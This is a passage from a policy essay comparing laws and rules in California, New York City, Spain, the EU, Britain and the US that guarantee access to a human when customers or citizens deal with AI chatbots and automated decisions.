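The Communications Workers of America's District 9, a union that represents customer service workers, sponsored the bill. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the union argued that people who cannot reach the services they need may lose their health, their job or the means to meet basic needs. It also warned that the technology could displace workers, and thought an automated tool could not fully understand their labour. A wider group of unions told the Senate that a customer who cannot reach a pharmacist may come to harm.

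ABC 10's *California Bill Proposes a 5-Minute Limit on Customer Service Hold Times* (2026) recounts that during the pandemic Zbur called a pharmacy about medication for his mother and was still on hold four hours later, after driving there with the phone. Nobody had answered the call, so the story is evidence against long queues more than against chatbots. An AI that could take a message or check a prescription might have helped.

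The legislature's analysts relied mainly on surveys of customers. The Assembly committee cites a paper by the polling company Ipsos in which 35% of respondents said chatbots solved their problems effectively and 88% preferred to talk to a person. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately.

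These surveys are a good reason to let customers choose to deal with a person, but they are weak evidence about safety. They date from about 2024, before the current models, and do not measure how many people were harmed because they could not reach a person. The unions' claim about pharmacies is plausible, and the state could check it by asking pharmacies and poison centres how often patients tried to phone before taking the wrong dose.

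### The objections of business groups

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) opposed the bill throughout. Its members included banks, insurers and technology companies, which would have to pay for any extra staff. In June the coalition argued that rigid time limits would make employees hurry, increasing mistakes and the risk of security failures. It also argued that businesses need to answer urgent calls before routine ones, which a deadline for every call could prevent.

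The concern about urgency was a good objection to the five-minute version. If 30 customers asked for a person at once and the company had ten agents free, the company would have had a legal reason to treat all 30 alike, even if two were reporting a gas leak. The final law allows the company to take those two first and give other customers appointments, but it doesn't require this, so a company that answers strictly in order also complies.

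The appointment option also addresses much of the complaint that companies would have to hire enough agents for their busiest hour. Suppose 300 customers ask for a person in that hour and each conversation takes eight minutes. The company would need 40 agents to serve them all within the hour. With 20 agents, it could serve 150 and book the other 150 for a quieter time.

The coalition was right that account problems can be hard to settle by phone. An agent may need documents to verify the caller's identity, and a rushed agent may mistake a thief for the account holder. CalChamber had similarly objected in April that the bill treated telephone service as the best kind. The enacted law lets companies without a phone line provide human help through other channels.

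In June CalChamber also asked whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute rule, or only one with the right skills, such as a fraud specialist. It wanted companies to know when they had complied. The question matters even more to customers, and the legislature settled it in the companies' favour by defining an agent broadly.

### The Reason Foundation's alternative

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in March that the five-minute limit ignored ordinary changes in demand. Its *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) also pointed out that the bill did not require companies to record or report how long customers waited, so prosecutors would have to prove violations from complaints alone.

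This criticism applies even more strongly to the final law, because the legislature later removed the complaints process as well. Prosecutors can demand a company's records when they investigate, but that helps only if the company kept them. Requiring large companies to log the time of each request and each connection would have cost them little, since call centre software usually records both.

The foundation preferred a standard based on whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or an AI. The advantage is that a company with an excellent AI would not have to employ people just to meet a deadline. But if the company decides which problems count as solved, it may include customers who gave up, as the containment rate does. An average would also hide the few customers who were in danger. A resolution standard would therefore need independent checks on a sample of cases, with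 serious ones counted separately.

### New York City's proposed rules

New York City's consumer protection agency has proposed rules that come closer to such a standard. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the agency announced the rules on 20 October and set a public hearing for 19 November. They would apply to companies of any size that do business in the city if technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating, including old telephone menus as well as AI.

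Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration wants to end "doom loops", in which a system keeps sending customers back to answers that do not help (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York*). A company that promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably put customers through these loops would commit a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice.

*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that under the draft, the city would presume that a company with no route to a person was breaking the rule, though the company could try to prove otherwise. Customers should be able to join the queue in a single step, such as pressing 0, and hear an estimate of the wait. If the queue is too long or nobody is working, the company would not have to provide a person immediately and could instead offer one of several alternatives, including an email address or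 a callback within a stated time.

At least once a year, companies would have to count how many automated contacts they resolved without a transfer and how many came from customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. A rise in the second number would suggest that some contacts counted as resolved were not. Neither number would identify customers who gave up for good, and annual totals would be too infrequent to catch new faults promptly. The records would still give the city evidence that California's prosecutors may lack.

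The case for the rules is mostly financial. The city cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which customers who used a chatbot resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. According to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), the city also cites research by that advocacy group and a centre at Columbia Law School. The Gartner result fits the idea that bots do worst when a customer disputes the company's own decision. But a bot may lack permission to refund money, so the low figure does not show that it failed to understand the dispute.

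Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Companies would also have to compensate the customers they harmed, which California's law does not provide for. Another provision would stop companies from using their reliance on technology as a defence for breaking any rule the agency enforces. This would add to the city's rules the principle that Jake Moffatt had to establish in his case against Air Canada.

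The agency seems likely to use these powers. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement under Samuel Levine, who became commissioner after working at the federal consumer protection agency. Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer quoted in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026), expects companies to keep automating under such laws, but to plan for more staff and save less money. If he is right, the rules will mostly affect how many people companies employ to support their AI.

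### Financial contracts and customer service in Europe

EU law gives consumers a right to human help when they buy financial services at a distance. Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, covers products such as loans bought online. A firm must explain the contract well enough for a consumer to judge whether it suits their needs and finances. If the firm uses online tools such as a chatbot to do this, the consumer can ask for a person before signing and, "in justified cases", afterwards.

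Unlike AB 1609, the directive has no revenue threshold and sets no number of minutes. The person's task is to explain the contract, which could prevent serious harm if a borrower learns in time that they might lose their home. A good adviser might also notice that someone else was pressing the customer to sign. But a customer who trusts a fraudster has little reason to ask for a person, and the fraudster may tell them not to. The bank staff who called the police about the roofers could act because the customers had to come to the counter anyway.

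Spain adopted a broader customer service law, Law 10/2025, in December 2025 and gave companies 12 months to adapt. It covers large companies in most industries, and companies of any size that provide basic services such as water, energy, transport and telecommunications. Customers who call can ask for a person, and on average, companies must answer 95% of those requests within three minutes.

The Spanish law addresses two weaknesses of California's. Companies must train their customer service staff, and providers of basic services must let people report an interruption at any hour. It also requires companies to measure the quality of their service and have the results audited.

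Its main target is still an average, so a power company that gets 10,000 requests a month to speak to a person could answer 500 late and comply. If all 500 came during one winter storm, they might include most of the people in danger that month.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints about their moderation decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Users can complain for at least six months after a platform removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Platforms must reverse a wrong decision without undue delay.

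This would help people such as Camille Hanson, who lost her accounts, and the journalist whose complaint about threats Meta mishandled, but the DSA protects only users in the EU.

"Supervision" could mean that a qualified person has to consider each complaint, or only that a person oversees a model and checks a few of the thousands of complaints it decides. Under the second reading, an appeal would lose most of what makes it useful.

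A reviewer also needs to hear the user's side. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the DSA, partly because their appeals process did not seem to let users explain their case or supply evidence. Meta disagreed that it had broken the law. If the Commission is right, hiring more reviewers would not be enough.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

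Article 22 of the GDPR is older and covers many more organisations. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person gives explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

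Guidance from European data protection authorities says that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. The court held that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.

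The EU's highest court closed another loophole in the same year. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. A company therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by buying the decisive judgment from a supplier.

The protection can still come too late. An organisation normally has a month to respond to a request and can sometimes take two more. A tenant whose housing benefit has stopped may lose the flat in that time. Unless a regulator or a court intervenes, each successful challenge also corrects only one person's case, as the tribunal rulings against Robodebt did.

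Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since the new rules took effect in February 2026, organisations have been able to automate most significant decisions without fitting one of the old exceptions. The stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. People can still find out about an automated decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

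So the British law makes it easier to remove people from the original decision while keeping them to hear objections. This could work well if an AI makes fewer mistakes than staff and most victims of its mistakes object. It protects people much less if they do not realize something has gone wrong. Changing the law also does not supply reviewers, so an employer that dismisses the original decision-makers may have to recruit and train other people to hear objections.

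### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI whether or not anyone objects. Under Article 14, developers must design such AI so that the people overseeing it can interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

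High-risk uses include deciding who receives essential public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, sorting emergency calls, and deciding which patients need emergency care first. An AI that took over the work of nurses on Denmark's medical helpline would probably count as high-risk.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply to the uses just mentioned from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI was not postponed, so a chatbot in the EU may already have to identify itself as an AI even though nobody has to oversee it yet.

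The Act does not require a person to look at every case, so an overseer might watch a dashboard and intervene when something seems wrong. The Act requires developers to help overseers remain aware that they may trust the AI too readily, but Ben Green's findings on human oversight suggest that awareness may not be enough.

Another provision, Article 27, is closer to the advance proof that Green wanted. Before using many kinds of high-risk AI, public bodies and some private organisations must assess who the system might harm, how people will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. This resembles the review that HSE recommends before a factory reorganises. Article 27 doesn't require the organisation to compare the AI with the staff it replaces, though an honest assessment of harm would be difficult without that comparison.

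### American federal policy

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. In October 2022 the White House published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out five principles for automated systems. The last was that people should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can quickly consider and remedy their problem. The *Blueprint* also called for this fallback to be accessible, effective and maintained, with proper training for its operators.

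The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was not binding, but it described a human fallback better than most laws do. One of its examples shows why reaching a person is not enough. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's and denied her pain relief. She found out what had happened, but her doctors were afraid to override the software. If AB 1609 had covered hospitals, her contact with those doctors would have counted as reaching a human.

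The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, turned some of these ideas into requirements in March 2024. Its memorandum M-24-10 applied to agencies' own use of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test the AI in realistic conditions, assess its effects and train the people who operated it. For AI that affected rights, they also had to notify people of adverse decisions, provide human review and, where practicable, let people opt out of the AI and deal with a human instead.

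In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21. The new memorandum created a single category of "high-impact" AI and gave agencies a year to comply. The table shows what it kept from the old one.

| Requirement | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment of likely effects | Yes | Yes |
| Training for operators | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | Yes | Yes |
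| Human review and appeal | Yes | Yes, where appropriate |
| Choice of a human instead of AI | Yes, where practicable | No |
| Notice of an adverse AI decision | Yes | No |

Losing the opt-out matters most to people who cannot use the automated service at all, for example because it cannot recognize their speech. The right to appeal a decision may not help them, because they may never get as far as a decision. Losing notice weakens appeals, since people who do not know that an AI was involved may not think to question what it did.

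But M-25-21 kept the requirements that do most to make automation a safety decision. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must still test it and assess its risks. The agency must also record who accepts those risks, and stop using the system if it does not meet the minimum standards. Senior AI officials can grant waivers, so the protection depends partly on how freely they do so. Neither memorandum applies to a private company's customers.

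### AI developers' own rules

Private companies must follow the usage policies of the developers whose models they use. Anthropic's policy, revised in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review content or decisions before they become final in uses such as health care, insurance, law and finance when the output goes to consumers. The business must also disclose that it uses AI. OpenAI's policy, revised in October 2025, forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including housing, credit, medical care and essential government services. Google has a similar rule for automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights.

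As written, Anthropic's rule is stricter than almost any law in this field. It covers therapy and mental health, and a professional could not approve every message in a live conversation before the user saw it. Taken literally, the rule therefore lets a chatbot supplement a mental health counsellor but not replace one.

These policies are hard to enforce. A developer can close the account of a business that breaks its rules, but it sees only the text that goes into and out of the model, so it can't tell whether a qualified nurse studied an answer for five minutes or an untrained clerk approved it in five seconds. The developer also earns money from these businesses, which gives it a reason not to enforce its rules. A user harmed by a business usually has no contract with the developer and can't insist on a review.

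A business can avoid a developer's usage policies by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. The licence may contain restrictions, but the developer can't enforce them by closing an account. Usage policies are most useful as a warning to careful businesses, which can write the same requirement into their own procedures and check that staff follow it.

### People who do not ask

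The access laws all work best for customers who know they need a person, such as someone disputing a bill or someone whose account a platform has closed. Front-line staff also help people who are in danger that nobody, including them, has recognised.

On the invented benefits helpline, a right to speak to a person would help only a minority of the callers the AI misses. Every year 600 callers are in urgent danger, and an AI that detects 60% of them misses 240. Suppose the law gives every caller this right, and a quarter of those 240 use it. Advisers then speak to 60 of them and notice the danger in 48 cases. The danger goes unnoticed for the other 192, who get a payment date and hang up. The agency could find as many people by improving the AI's detection rate from 60% to 68%.

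The right to reach a person is still worth having, because it also helps callers whose problems the AI correctly identifies but cannot solve. But an agency that spent its whole budget on answering requests for a person within 15 minutes might have no money left to find the people who never ask for one.

Some laws do require action without a request. Under Article 18 of the DSA, a company that hosts users' posts must tell the authorities if it becomes aware of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty depends on awareness, so it does not help if a moderation model misses the threat. It also does not cover most people at risk of suicide, because they are not victims of a crime.

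Since January 2026, California has also required companies that offer "companion" chatbots, which are designed to meet social needs, to maintain a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The law excludes bots used only for customer service. AB 1609 covers those bots but has no such requirement. A customer who tells an insurer's chatbot that they no longer want to live has a right to ask for an agent, but neither law requires the chatbot to offer one.

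The AI Act comes closest to filling this gap, because it requires oversight and, for public bodies, an assessment of possible harm before they use the AI. But it classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. An AI that decides who receives housing benefit is high-risk, while one that tells callers when their next payment will arrive probably is not. The benefits agency could replace its advisers without an assessment under the Act, because noticing that a caller had no food was never officially part of their job. HSE avoids this mistake in its guidance to chemical plants by telling employers to look beyond each person's daily job.
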